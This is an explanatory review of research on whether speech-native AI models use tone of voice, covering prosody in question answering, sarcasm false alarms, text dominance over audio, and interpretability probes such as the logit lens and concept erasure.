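A speaker's words and voice can convey different emotions. In most tasks the two don't conflict, and the question is whether a model gets anything from the voice that it doesn't get from the words. In *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025) trained models to listen to a question and a passage and mark the part of the passage that contained the answer.

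They made two altered versions of the recordings. In one, they flattened the pitch and loudness, which left the words and their timing. In the other, they removed all sound above 300 hertz, which kept the melody and rhythm but made most of the words unintelligible. They trained and tested a model on each version, and scored how much the stretch of audio it chose overlapped with the correct one, with 100 as a perfect score. They also repeated the test after pairing each passage with the wrong question.

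| Recordings | Right question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 36.0 | 17.1 |
| Flattened pitch and loudness | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| Muffled | 18.3 | 9.8 |

White noise gave a score of 6.0, so the model got a lot of information from muffled speech. Chi and colleagues suggest that pauses and changes in pitch show where a speaker says something important. When the words were available, natural prosody added only 2.6 points. When the researchers trained a model mostly on muffled speech, with clear words in about a tenth of the recordings, it still quickly learned to use the words.

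Prosody probably contributed less to the 18.3 than it seems. A speech recogniser trained on muffled speech had an error rate of 44.5% on these recordings, so it could still recognise a fair number of words. The score also fell by almost half when the question was wrong. That is hard to explain if the model had only melody, because the melody of "When was the bridge built?" doesn't show that the question is about a bridge.

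### Mismatches that nobody staged

Researchers designed most of these conflicts, and combinations such as good news in a miserable voice are rare in ordinary speech. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, instead looked for mismatches in existing recordings. They rated the words and the voice on the same three scales: pleasantness, excitement, and sense of control. The scores for the words came from a published list of word ratings, and those for the voice came from a trained model. A larger gap between the two sets of scores meant a greater mismatch.

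Jing and Laban tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 in June 2026. When the model received both audio and transcript, each standard increase in mismatch raised the odds of a wrong answer by 25% on acted sentences, 15% on dialogue from *Friends* and 20% on online opinion videos. They argue that the voice must affect the model's answers, because otherwise a mismatch would do no more harm with audio than without it. They suggest that the model processes both the words and the voice but fails to reconcile them.

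Only the acted sentences clearly support this. On the opinion videos, mismatch raised the odds of an error by 22% when the model had only the transcript, so hearing the voice can't explain the increase. On *Friends*, the difference between the two conditions was too small to distinguish from chance, and it disappeared when the researchers used another model to rate the voices. Even two human raters agreed only moderately on which of the acted sentences contained a mismatch.

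Adding the recording raised gpt-audio's overall accuracy on the acted sentences, which had been written to express an emotion, from 84.7% to 87.3% or from 81.4% to 90.7%, depending on the prompt. On *Friends*, it lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 58.0% or from 60.6% to 54.0%. Yet the voice should help more with *Friends*, because in almost a quarter of its mismatched lines the voice pointed to the right emotion and the words to a wrong one, compared with about 3% of the acted ones.

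### False alarms for sarcasm

A model that follows the words will miss sarcasm. Giving it the speaker's voice can cause the opposite mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues, who also measured how sarcasm sounds in English sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, asked Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni whether each clip was sarcastic. They compared five kinds of input:

- the transcript
- the speech
- the speech muffled at 300 hertz
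- the transcript and the speech
- the transcript and the muffled speech

They first used software to remove background noise and studio laughter, which would have been a strong hint.

Muffled speech alone was almost useless for detecting sarcasm with Qwen3-Omni, which hardly ever labeled it sarcastic. Adding ordinary speech to the transcript made the model label more clips sarcastic, whether or not they were. False alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips in English and 8.6% in Chinese, while missed sarcasm fell by 7.5% and 9.7%. So in English, the audio caused more mistakes than it prevented. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the same shift in Chinese but hardly changed in English.

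The study's abstract and conclusion state that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm, but its results contradict this. Adding audio reduced the number of sarcastic clips missed, and because the total number of sarcastic clips is fixed, it must also have increased the number detected.

The study also reports higher F1 scores with audio. F1 combines the share of sarcastic clips that a model finds with the share of its "sarcastic" verdicts that are right. Averaged over the three parts into which the researchers divided each collection, adding speech to the transcript raised F1 by 1.0 to 6.8 points. In English, that average hides a fall on the largest part:

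| F1 on the largest part | Transcript | Transcript and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, English | 63.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni, English | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, Chinese | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, Chinese | 67.7 | 71.5 |

F1 can also be fairly high for a model that labels too many clips as sarcastic. Half of these clips are sarcastic, so a program that called all of them sarcastic would score about 67. The evidence that audio helped is therefore reasonable for Chinese and weak for English.

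Chen, Wei and colleagues then compared the false alarms with sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. The false alarms had higher pitch and more frequent or more irregular pauses. These differences were small, but they don't match the real sarcasm in these collections, which had lower pitch in English, and more pitch peaks and a longer total pause time in Chinese. The researchers conclude that the models associate sarcasm with a stereotype of expressive speech.

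In one example, a character says "You had no relationship!!" and means it, but Qwen3-Omni labels the line sarcastic. Its written reasoning describes the delivery as playful and exaggerated, and cites the contrast with the serious words as evidence of sarcasm. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but this explanation fits the pattern of errors.

### Changing only the pitch and the pauses

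To test whether pitch and pauses caused the false alarms, the researchers took sincere clips that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses, making the English ones about one and a half times as long. These changes stayed within the range of the natural recordings.

The models now called 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, and 19% to 41% of the Chinese ones. The highest figure was for Qwen3-Omni with a transcript and muffled speech, a combination that no product is likely to use. It did better with ordinary speech, perhaps because the rest of the voice made the raised pitch sound less odd. (These percentages are approximate. The study gives 95 as the number of English clips, and 60.53% of 95 isn't a whole number.)

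The edit also worked on Gemini 3 Flash, but less well, changing its verdict on 5% to 17% of clips. Audio had already increased that model's false alarms by up to 13.6 percentage points in English. An edit based on Gemini's own mistakes worked better, fooling the model on about 30% of clips in one English test. Qwen is therefore not the only model with this weakness, but the exact stereotype may differ between models.

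It is less certain how much of the effect is due to pitch and pauses. Editing also degrades a recording slightly, and a model's verdict on a borderline clip may change for unrelated reasons. The researchers could have checked this with a sham edit, which passes a clip through the same software without altering its pitch or pauses, but they don't report one. They did reverse the edit on clips that had caused false alarms, and 30% to 56% of the verdicts became correct. This supports their explanation, although some of these verdicts would have changed anyway if any disturbance can change the verdict on a borderline clip.

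### Ignoring the voice and reading too much into it

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, found that Qwen3-Omni both neglected the voice and overreacted to it in the same experiment, tendencies that may seem inconsistent when models show them in separate experiments. They made versions of English and Mandarin clips that kept the words but flattened the delivery, kept the delivery but made the words unintelligible, or removed most of both. They recorded the model's verdicts and how strongly it leaned towards "yes, sarcastic".

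The table shows how often the model leaned more strongly towards "yes" for the sarcastic clip in a randomly chosen pair of one sarcastic and one sincere clip. Guessing would give 50%.

| Version | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Words kept | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Delivery kept | 37.0% | 54.9% |
| Neither kept | 34.3% | 47.1% |

Without intelligible words, the model never answered "sarcastic", but it still responded to the voice. Restoring only the delivery made it lean further towards "sarcastic" on 83% of the English clips and 75% of the Mandarin ones, compared with versions that had neither the words nor the delivery. It did so almost as much for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones, so the model reacts to an expressive voice but can't tell whether that voice is sarcastic.

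The English scores fell below 50% because the model was less likely to label longer unintelligible clips as sarcastic, and the sarcastic clips happened to be longer. When Sun and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage of words over delivery shrank by more than half in English, but it remained in both languages. Adding the original delivery to the words still raised the English score by 10.6 points. The gain was 9.0 points when the comparison was between clips of the same speaker, so the model wasn't just learning which characters are sarcastic.

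When someone says "Great, put another meeting in my Friday" sarcastically, an assistant that ignores the voice books the meeting, while one that reads too much into the voice refuses to book it even for someone who is cheerful and pauses to check their diary. Since most remarks are sincere, false alarms could easily become the more common mistake. Half of the sitcom clips were sarcastic, so Qwen3-Omni's extra false alarms affected about 20% of the sincere clips, and its extra detections about 15% of the sarcastic ones. If those rates applied to 1,000 remarks of which 50 were sarcastic, adding the voice would catch seven or eight more sarcastic remarks and wrongly flag about 190 more sincere ones.

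That is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary assistant, which isn't asked to judge every sentence for sarcasm and whose users are rarely performing comedy. None of these experiments tested the voice models now in ChatGPT or Gemini Live. But the calculation shows why a model that scores higher on a balanced test isn't necessarily better to talk to.

### People and a model judging the same clips

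Li and colleagues had 66 listeners rate 192 clips of synthetic speech for sarcasm. They also gave the clips to Qwen3-Omni and told it to judge by the voice. The table shows how much each cue raised the rating on a five-point scale.

| Cue | Listeners | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Loud instead of soft | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Flat instead of lively pitch | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Slow instead of fast | 0.06 | 0.31 |

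Only the listeners' response to loudness and the model's response to speed were clearly distinguishable from chance. The two sets of ratings didn't correlate (−0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Noise explains some of the disagreement, because each clip had only about eight listeners and people disagree a lot about sarcasm. But that much noise would weaken a strong correlation without removing it.

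The model may be right to treat slow speech as a sign of sarcasm. Sarcastic speakers do tend to take longer, and in this respect the model's ratings fit recordings of real sarcasm better than the listeners' ratings do. But the listeners are the better guide for an assistant, because speakers choose a tone they expect other people to understand.

### What a specialised detector finds

If a general-purpose model gets little from the voice, the voice may carry little useful information. A detector trained for the task gives some idea of how much is available. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses only audio. It summarises the whole clip in ten numbers, such as average pitch and the variation in loudness, and also tracks the sound from moment to moment with WavLM, a model trained on large amounts of recorded speech. Another network combines the two and produces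 a score meant to show how far the details depart from the overall mood.

| Recordings | Accuracy | F1 | F1 if every clip were called sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sitcoms | 73.3% | 75.3 | 67 |
| English podcasts | 63.6% | 62.9 | 67 |
| German online videos | 61.5% | 65.6 | 72 |

The last column is calculated from the share of sarcastic clips in each collection. It shows that the F1 scores for podcasts and German are less impressive than they look. Accuracy is a better guide. On podcasts it was moderately above the 50% expected from guessing, and in German, with only 213 clips, it was close to the 56% the detector would have got by always answering "sarcastic".

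On the sitcoms, ProSarc used information in the audio that Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, did not. Qwen3-Omni had an F1 of 66.6 from speech alone on the largest part of the same collection, but unlike ProSarc, it had no training on sarcasm.

It is less clear that the information is prosody. When Singh and colleagues gave a standard classifier thousands of conventional measurements of the sound, its accuracy was 53.5%, barely better than guessing. Most of ProSarc's success comes from WavLM, a large speech model, and such models also encode words and voices. Replacing WavLM with a smaller version cut ProSarc's F1 from 75.3 to 53.2. The part meant to detect departures from the overall mood added only about three points, and nothing in the training forces it to measure such departures. ProSarc never receives a transcript, but it may still recognise a sarcastic phrase, or a character who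 is usually sarcastic.

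## What happens to tone inside a speech-native model

ProSarc extracted more information from the sitcom recordings than Qwen3-Omni did. Qwen3-Omni may have lost the tone before it produced an answer, or kept it and not used it. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have begun to examine the model's processing stages between the recording and the answer.

### Why text might dominate

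One explanation for lexical dominance is that encoders trained to recognise words discard tone. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), speech-native models typically use the encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper. Qwen3-Omni's developers trained their own encoder on 20 million hours of audio, but 90% of the training data was also for transcription.

Another explanation is that the backbone has had far more practice with words than with anything else the projector sends it.

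Developers may also train the combined model to ignore tone without meaning to. Ultravox, from the company Fixie, is the clearest case. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox*, the developers froze the backbone and trained the other parts so that the system's output for a recording would match the backbone's output for text. Suppose the training data contained "cancel it" twice, once as an order and once as a question, with the same transcript. Both recordings would have the same target, because the backbone would receive the same words each time. The training error is lowest when the system treats the two recordings identically, so perfect training would produce the equivalent of a cascade.

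*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (2024) describes another assistant that learned from a text model's responses to transcripts. With this method, nobody has to write example answers, and the model is less likely to forget what its backbone knew. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* similarly treats misalignment between speech and text as a cause of poor understanding, and tries to remove it through training. Removing it is sensible for general knowledge questions, but "Cancel it?" and "Cancel it" ought to get different replies.

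The training methods are documented, but it is an inference that they cause lexical dominance. For Ultravox the inference is modest, because its website describes understanding timing and emotion as a future capability.

The encoder explanation is the easiest to test, and it mostly fails. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, confused and whispered. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the style from a network's internal vectors, using recordings of three speakers for training and the fourth for testing. The probe was right about 51% of the time with vectors from Whisper's first layer and over 80% of the time with vectors from its last layers, compared with 14% for guessing. Style therefore became easier to identify as the recording passed through an encoder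 trained only to transcribe. Perhaps Whisper has to detect whispering in order to transcribe whispered words.

The encoders of three speech-native models did equally well, at 82% to 85%. But they were distinguishing broad differences in style, and detecting stress on a single word is harder than telling a whisper from a laugh.

### Comparing a model with its own backbone

If Ultravox learned to imitate a text model, it should behave like a cascade. Billa tested this idea, the cascade equivalence hypothesis, in February 2026. It applies to tasks where the audio adds little to the transcript. Billa calls what the audio adds the acoustic surplus:

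ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Yadavalli and colleagues used this subtraction to get 0.20 bits for sarcasm, where Y is the correct answer, A is the audio and T is the transcript. The surplus is close to zero for text-sufficient tasks. Billa includes news topics, review sentiment and commonsense questions in this group, but not emotion or sarcasm.

Besides tone, the surplus includes words that the recogniser got wrong. Tone can hardly matter for the text-sufficient tasks, because Billa had speech synthesisers read written test items aloud, and a synthesiser that has only the text can't add information about the answer.

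Comparing Ultravox with just any cascade would be unfair, since they might disagree only because their language models reason differently. Billa therefore gave Whisper's transcripts to Llama-3.1-8B, Ultravox's own backbone, and compared the two systems' answers item by item. The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two systems always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Ultravox and its matched cascade scored 0.93 on news topics, which means they gave the same answer for about 95% of stories if the four topics were equally common. Agreement was lower on emotion, at 0.52, and on sarcasm, at 0.55. Against a cascade with a different backbone, the sarcasm figure was only 0.25, so disagreement that seems to come from how the systems process audio can come largely from how their backbones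 reason.

The two systems also often made the same mistakes. When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. The figure was 85% for commonsense questions and 68% for emotion. If all wrong answers were equally likely, the systems would match by chance 33%, 25% and 17% of the time. Some wrong answers are more likely than others. For example, almost any system might file a story about Cisco and Microsoft under business instead of technology. But systems with the same backbone shared more errors than systems with different ones. In 81% of the shared errors on news, the transcript was correct and the reasoning was wrong.

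A lower κ on emotion doesn't show that Ultravox was using the voice. The table gives accuracy on clean recordings. The strong cascade combines the large version of Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | News topic | Emotion in *Friends* | Sarcasm in sitcoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cascade | 85.0% | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 83.3% | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.5% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 81.5% | 30.2% | 61.0% |
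| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6% | 51.9% | 68.1% |

Although the three open models received the actors' voices, they did worse on emotion than a system that received only the script. Receiving audio directly didn't help them cope with noise either. On tasks where a transcript suffices, loud babble lowered the strong cascade's scores by at most 4.2 points and those of speech-native models by up to 12.7.

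### Gemini and Qwen2-Audio as exceptions

Gemini scored 8.1 points higher than the strong cascade on sarcasm, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance with 690 clips. Yadavalli and colleagues' estimates for the same sitcom clips correspond to roughly 58% accuracy from text and 77% from audio, so Gemini's accuracy is about halfway between the two.

Gemini may have detected more sarcasm because it used the voice, or because a better language model finds more sarcasm in the words. Billa couldn't build a matched cascade because Gemini's backbone isn't public. Gemini's score from transcripts alone would help to settle the question, but Billa doesn't report one. On emotion, where the voice should also help, Gemini led by 0.1 points.

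Qwen2-Audio agreed least with its supposed cascade. Its κ was 0.05 on sarcasm, and Billa concludes that it "genuinely diverges". But its accuracy on sarcasm was barely better than guessing, and a model that mostly guesses will have low agreement with any other system.

The cascade may also have had the wrong backbone. Billa used Qwen2-7B, but *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the older Qwen-7B as Qwen2-Audio's language model. Billa examined layers numbered 0 to 31 inside Qwen2-Audio, which fits the 32 layers that *Qwen-Audio* (2023) gives for Qwen-7B, whereas Qwen2-7B has 28. Some of the divergence may therefore come from comparing two different language models, which matching should prevent.

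Chu and colleagues, who developed Qwen2-Audio, also report a better result for it on emotion, 55.3% on dialogue from the same *Friends* collection compared with Billa's 43.6%. They may have used a different version of the model or a different prompt, but their figure would put it ahead of the strong cascade. The evidence from Ultravox for cascade equivalence is much stronger than the evidence from Qwen2-Audio against it.

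### Finding a transcript inside the model

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so Billa also looked for a transcript inside the speech-native models. A backbone processes its input in layers, around 30 of them in these models. At each position in the input it has a vector called a hidden state, which every layer revises. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large table of numbers, which gives each item in its vocabulary a score. It normally uses these scores to choose the next word. The logit lens is a way of applying this last step early:

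1. Run a recording through the model and save the hidden states at the positions that contain audio.
2. Take the states after, say, layer 20 and rescale them as the model would rescale its final ones.
3. Multiply them by the model's own table and note the top-scoring word at each position.
4. Count how many of these words appear in the true transcript.

In Ultravox, hardly any did before layer 16, but the share reached 8% at layer 20 and 34% at layer 31. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, and the output included fragments in several languages.

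Ultravox evidently forms something like a rough transcript internally. To test whether this transcript could explain Ultravox's answers, Billa gave the decoded words to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, Llama's answers matched Ultravox's (κ = 0.94) more closely than the ordinary cascade's did. Agreement was much lower on sentiment (κ = 0.14) and commonsense questions (κ = 0.25). A word like "football" is enough to identify a topic, but losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. The low figures don't show that Ultravox used something other than the transcript, because the internal transcript may be more accurate than the words the lens decoded.

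### Erasing the words or the pitch

The logit lens shows that information is present. To test whether a model needs it, Billa removed it with a method called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. To erase pitch and loudness, for example:

1. Collect hidden states for many recordings whose pitch and loudness are known.
2. Find the directions in the space of hidden states along which a linear formula could predict those two features.
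3. Remove each state's component along these directions, changing the rest as little as possible, so that no linear formula can predict the features any more.
4. Do this at nine layers at once while the model works on a task, including while it writes its answer.
5. See how far its accuracy falls, and compare this with the effect of removing random directions.

Billa erased text in several ways. One version targeted the identity of the first word and another the sequence of letters.

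| What Billa erased | Ultravox: news | Ultravox: emotion | Ultravox: sarcasm | Qwen2-Audio: news | Qwen2-Audio: emotion | Qwen2-Audio: sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 40.8% | 57.2% | 80.6% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| First word (159 directions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Letter sequence (49) | 9.0% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Pitch and loudness (2) | 70.0% | 37.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 25.5% | 50.0% |
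| Random (159) | 78.9% | 18.9% | 51.2% | 74.0% | 19.1% | 50.0% |

Billa concludes that text representations are necessary for these tasks. That is probably true, but the 0% scores are weak evidence for it. A working model that knew nothing about a story would still guess about a quarter of the topics and about half of the sarcasm questions correctly. A model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving usable answers. The erasure continued while the models were writing, so it may have removed what they needed to produce words, regardless of what they had understood from the recording. The random control doesn't rule this out, because randomly chosen directions are less likely to matter for writing.

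The results for pitch and loudness are just as hard to interpret. Erasing them lowered Ultravox's score by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, which Billa takes as a sign that the model has this information but hardly uses it. Yet the same erasure lowered its score on news topics, where tone shouldn't matter, by 12.9 points. In Qwen2-Audio, it lowered the emotion score by 18.0 points, but random erasure lowered it by 24.4. Erasing pitch and loudness also damaged Qwen2-Audio's representation of the text, so they are entangled with the text in that model, and Billa advises caution about the emotion results.

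In the probes, a linear formula could account for 63% of the variation in pitch from Qwen2-Audio's first layer and 48% from the last layer examined. For Ultravox, the figures were 37% and 31%. The backbone therefore loses some of the pitch information but keeps most of it.

### Tone not heard, misread or not used

In August 2026, Peng and Nuchged proposed a way to separate failures that look the same from outside. Suppose a user says "Cancel it?" with a rise and the model treats it as an instruction. There are three possible failures:

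- not heard: the vectors that reach the backbone no longer distinguish the question from the instruction
- misread: the difference reaches the backbone, but its hidden states represent the utterance as an instruction
- represented but unused: the hidden states indicate a question, but the answer doesn't reflect it

Peng and Nuchged tested four open models on questions and statements with nearly the same words, and on two collections of actors saying the same sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. They first trained probes on what each projector sent to the backbone, and compared the results with those from an untrained copy of the audio components. Three of the models passed on both intonation and emotion. Probes trained on their projectors' output told questions from statements 71% to 81% of the time. Phi-4 passed on intonation, but probes identified emotion no better from its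 vectors than from the untrained copy's.

They then applied the logit lens at the position where the model is about to answer, to see whether the model leans more towards "question" for real questions than for statements, even if it answers "statement" for both.

The last step was to measure how much the voice changed the answer. A model might call "you remembered the lilies" a statement because of the words, so the researchers also tested it on text. In the baseline condition it got only the transcript, without punctuation. In the reference condition, the transcript came with a written cue, such as "asking a question" in brackets. The score is the share of the distance between the two that the recording covers:

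recovery = (audio − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

If a model recognises 10% of questions from the plain text, 100% with the cue and 40% from the recording, the recording gains 30 of the 90 points that the cue gains, so its recovery is 33%. The table shows the actual results alongside Peng and Nuchged's diagnoses.

| Model | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D collection | Emotion, VESUS collection |
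|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, unused | 48%, unused | 24%, partly misread |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, unused | 23%, not heard | 16%, not heard |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, unused | 92%, nearly full use | 43%, unused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, unused | excluded | 59%, unused |

DeSTA's developers had trained it on CREMA-D. The diagnosis was "unused", which includes partial use, for seven of the eleven pairs of model and task. In the most extreme case, DeSTA's hidden states separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" every time unless the written cue was there.

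The count of seven depends on some debatable choices. The reference is a demanding standard because the written cue practically contains the answer, whereas recordings can be ambiguous even to people. On VESUS, Audio Flamingo named the right emotion 57% of the time, and a probe trained on its projector's output reached 69%. That 12-point gap is real, but it looks smaller than a recovery of 43% suggests.

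The question test also used only three pairs of sentences, though 72 speakers read them. In one pair, the words alone distinguished the statement, "We live in Ealing", from the question, "You live in Ealing?" The hidden states of the other three models also contained less information about intonation than DeSTA's did. A linear probe could extract only 0.23 to 0.41 of the one available bit from them.

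"Not heard" may also be too strong for Phi-4 on CREMA-D. Peng and Nuchged could still extract 0.93 of about 2 bits about emotion from a late layer of its backbone. The actors' words didn't reveal the emotion, so that information must have come through the projector, and the probe there must have missed it. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is gone.

### Pushing a model towards an answer

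Peng and Nuchged next changed the hidden states to see whether the answer would change to match. For the first kind of edit, they averaged a model's late hidden states over many questions and over many statements, then subtracted the statement average from the question average. This gave a direction from "statement" towards "question". They added it to the hidden state for a new recording, with a multiplier to control the strength, and let the model finish.

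The edit moved the odds in the expected direction in all 18 combinations tested, and in 15 of them recognition of the targeted class reached 100%. These combinations split emotion into two contrasts, happy versus sad and angry versus neutral. Without the edit, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 13.8% of real questions. It recognised 73.8% with an edit strength of 1 and all of them with a strength of 3.

This may not be a repair, because the researchers add the same direction to every recording, whether or not the speaker is asking something. Suppose a model answers "question" whenever an internal score is above zero. Real questions score between −3 and −1, and statements between −7 and −5. Adding 4 to every score would make the model classify both correctly. Adding 8 would also make it recognise every real question, but it would call every statement a question too.

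Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that a strong enough push also moves some recordings across the line that shouldn't cross it. They describe the effect as biasing the model towards one answer, not restoring the correct decision. To use it as a repair, someone would have to find a strength that helped with questions without causing errors on statements, and then show that it worked on other sentences.

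Their second kind of edit is better evidence that tone affects the answer. They replaced a statement's hidden state with the one from the matching question, and also did the reverse. The odds moved towards "question" in the first case and towards "statement" in the second. The same swap at the first layer had almost no effect, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the result.

The swap also helps to explain DeSTA's score of 0%. Putting in a question's hidden state raised the log-odds of "question" by 7.15, which multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. Yet DeSTA still answers "statement" to real questions, so its preference for that answer must be stronger still. It responds to intonation, but never enough to change its mind. (Adding the average direction moved DeSTA much less, and it isn't clear why.)

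Much of the recoverable signal was concentrated in a small part of the hidden state. The researchers broke the states down into tens of thousands of simpler features and found that 33 to 102 of them accounted for most of the effect. For emotion, some of the most important features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo correlated with loudness at 0.51 to 0.73. For questions, the correlation with rising or falling pitch was weaker, at about 0.3, so the models may be responding to a more complicated pattern than a simple rise.

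### Two Qwen models that respond differently

If developers train a model to give answers that depend only on words, training it on different answers should change how it treats the voice. Koduru and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They asked three models to describe the tone of each recording, then used software to match the descriptions to the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 53.7% of the time, Chroma 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%.

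A probe could still identify the speaking style from Qwen2-Audio's last layer 79% of the time, but the model itself recognised only 1% of whispers, compared with 94% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The gap between probe and answer arises partly because the probe learned the seven style labels, while the models had to describe the style in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which is wrong but suggests that it detected the slow, quiet delivery. Chroma answered "angry" for all seven styles of "Go to hell!", including laughing and whispering.

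The researchers also measured whether each model's descriptions depended more on the sentence or on the style. They calculated the link between the descriptions and each of these, using a version of mutual information adjusted for the number of categories, then divided the sentence link by the sum of the two. A score near 1 means the descriptions depended much more on the sentence than on the style. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98, Chroma 0.84 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.27.

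There were far more sentences than styles, which inflated the scores. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven topics to make the comparison fairer, the scores fell to 0.79, 0.32 and 0.02. The order stayed the same, but Chroma no longer looks like a model that mainly follows the words.

Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between the Qwen models to training. Developers trained Qwen2-Audio to produce only text, but trained Qwen2.5-Omni to produce speech as well, which should favor retaining information about how things sound. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Qwen2.5-Omni also has a different projector, a later backbone and different training data. Chroma also learned to generate speech, and even to clone voices, but it described tone poorly. Qwen2.5-Omni isn't reliably sensitive to tone either, as its results on LISTEN showed.

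### What outweighs the voice

Even a model that detects the tone may give more weight to text. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings paired with contradictory text, such as a woman's voice with a claim that the speaker was male. On average, the answers followed the text 78% of the time.

In Qwen2-Audio, a probe could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from what reached the backbone. Yet by one estimate, the text had about 18 times as much influence on the answer as the audio. Amplifying the audio signal fivefold nearly destroyed the model's ability to do the task and didn't make it follow the audio.

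Weakening the text worked better. While the model wrote a free description, the researchers blocked its middle layers from attending to the false claim. The share of descriptions that repeated the wrong emotion fell from 100% to 38%, and the share that named the right one rose from 0% to 50%. The model could evidently use the voice when the text didn't compete with it. But these tests used a few dozen recordings at most. When somebody says "I'm so happy" in a sad voice, the words and the tone are in the same audio, so blocking one without the other would be much harder.

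Banerjee and colleagues state that the method works only for free descriptions and not for multiple-choice answers, so standard tests could miss its effect. Their results are less clear-cut. In multiple choice, blocking only the final answer's access to the claim did almost nothing, because the model had already copied the claim's content into its representation of the question and options. Blocking access for everything after the claim raised the share of answers that followed the emotion in the voice from 0% to 53%, but it also cut the model's general ability at the task from 100% to 37%.

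Models can favor text over audio even when tone isn't involved. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a spoken sentence and a written version with one detail changed, such as "five cats" for "three cats", and told them to trust what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the altered text 16.6% of the time, but only 1.6% of the time when Billa replaced the recording with its transcript. The model had understood the speech, since it answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recordings alone. Asking it to transcribe the recording first made it follow the altered text more often.

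These results point to the backbone, as does an experiment in which Billa trained different parts of Ultravox on conflicts of this kind. Training only the projector made the model follow the text more, while adjusting the backbone made it follow the text less. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports that the hidden states for audio become more similar to those for text in the late layers of Ultravox and a Qwen model. When the researchers disabled the components that carried the text, the answers shifted towards the audio.

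Studies of this kind can be hard to reproduce. Banerjee and colleagues tried a repair from *Who Wins the Conflict?* that copies late hidden states for audio back into earlier layers. Earlier work had reported a gain of 16 percentage points, but they found a gain of less than one. They made new recordings with a different synthesiser and suspect that the method is sensitive to its settings.

### Larger models and models that speak

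Most of the models whose internals researchers have studied have between 5 and 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are small by 2026 standards, and researchers can study them because their developers published the parameters. A larger model may weigh tone of voice better, but size alone isn't enough. Banerjee and colleagues tested a model with 30 billion parameters, and it followed the words in 99% of cases where the words and the voice conveyed different emotions.

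Nobody outside Google can run a logit lens on Gemini. Its sarcasm score is a reason not to assume it works like Ultravox, but that is a single score from an old version. Peng and Nuchged left out Qwen3-Omni because it sends different parts of its input through different sub-networks, which their methods can't easily follow.

They also left out speech-to-speech models, which now run ChatGPT's voice mode and Gemini Live. Koduru and colleagues did include two models that can speak, but scored only their text output. A system that generates speech has to choose a tone for its reply, and might use the caller's tone to do so even if it couldn't name that tone.

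Most of these experiments asked a model to choose or name a label, but users rarely want one. A user who says "Cancel it?" won't ask whether that was a question or a statement. The assistant could correctly label it a question and cancel the booking anyway, or mislabel it a statement and still ask what the user meant.

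## Spoken-dialogue benchmarks: does the reply change when the tone does?

An assistant can recognise that a caller sounds sad and still answer as if nothing were wrong. *WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested both recognition and response in five speech-native models, including GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni. When asked to identify the emotion in a speaker's voice, the models were right 75% to 93% of the time. When told to speak with a particular emotion, they succeeded 50% to 96% of the time. In a third test, speakers talked without mentioning how they felt or sounded. Someone might say "My life is a mess" in an exhausted voice, and the model should reply with comforting words in a gentle voice. Gemini 3 Pro Preview marked these replies out of 10, and the five models averaged between 2.6 and 2.8.

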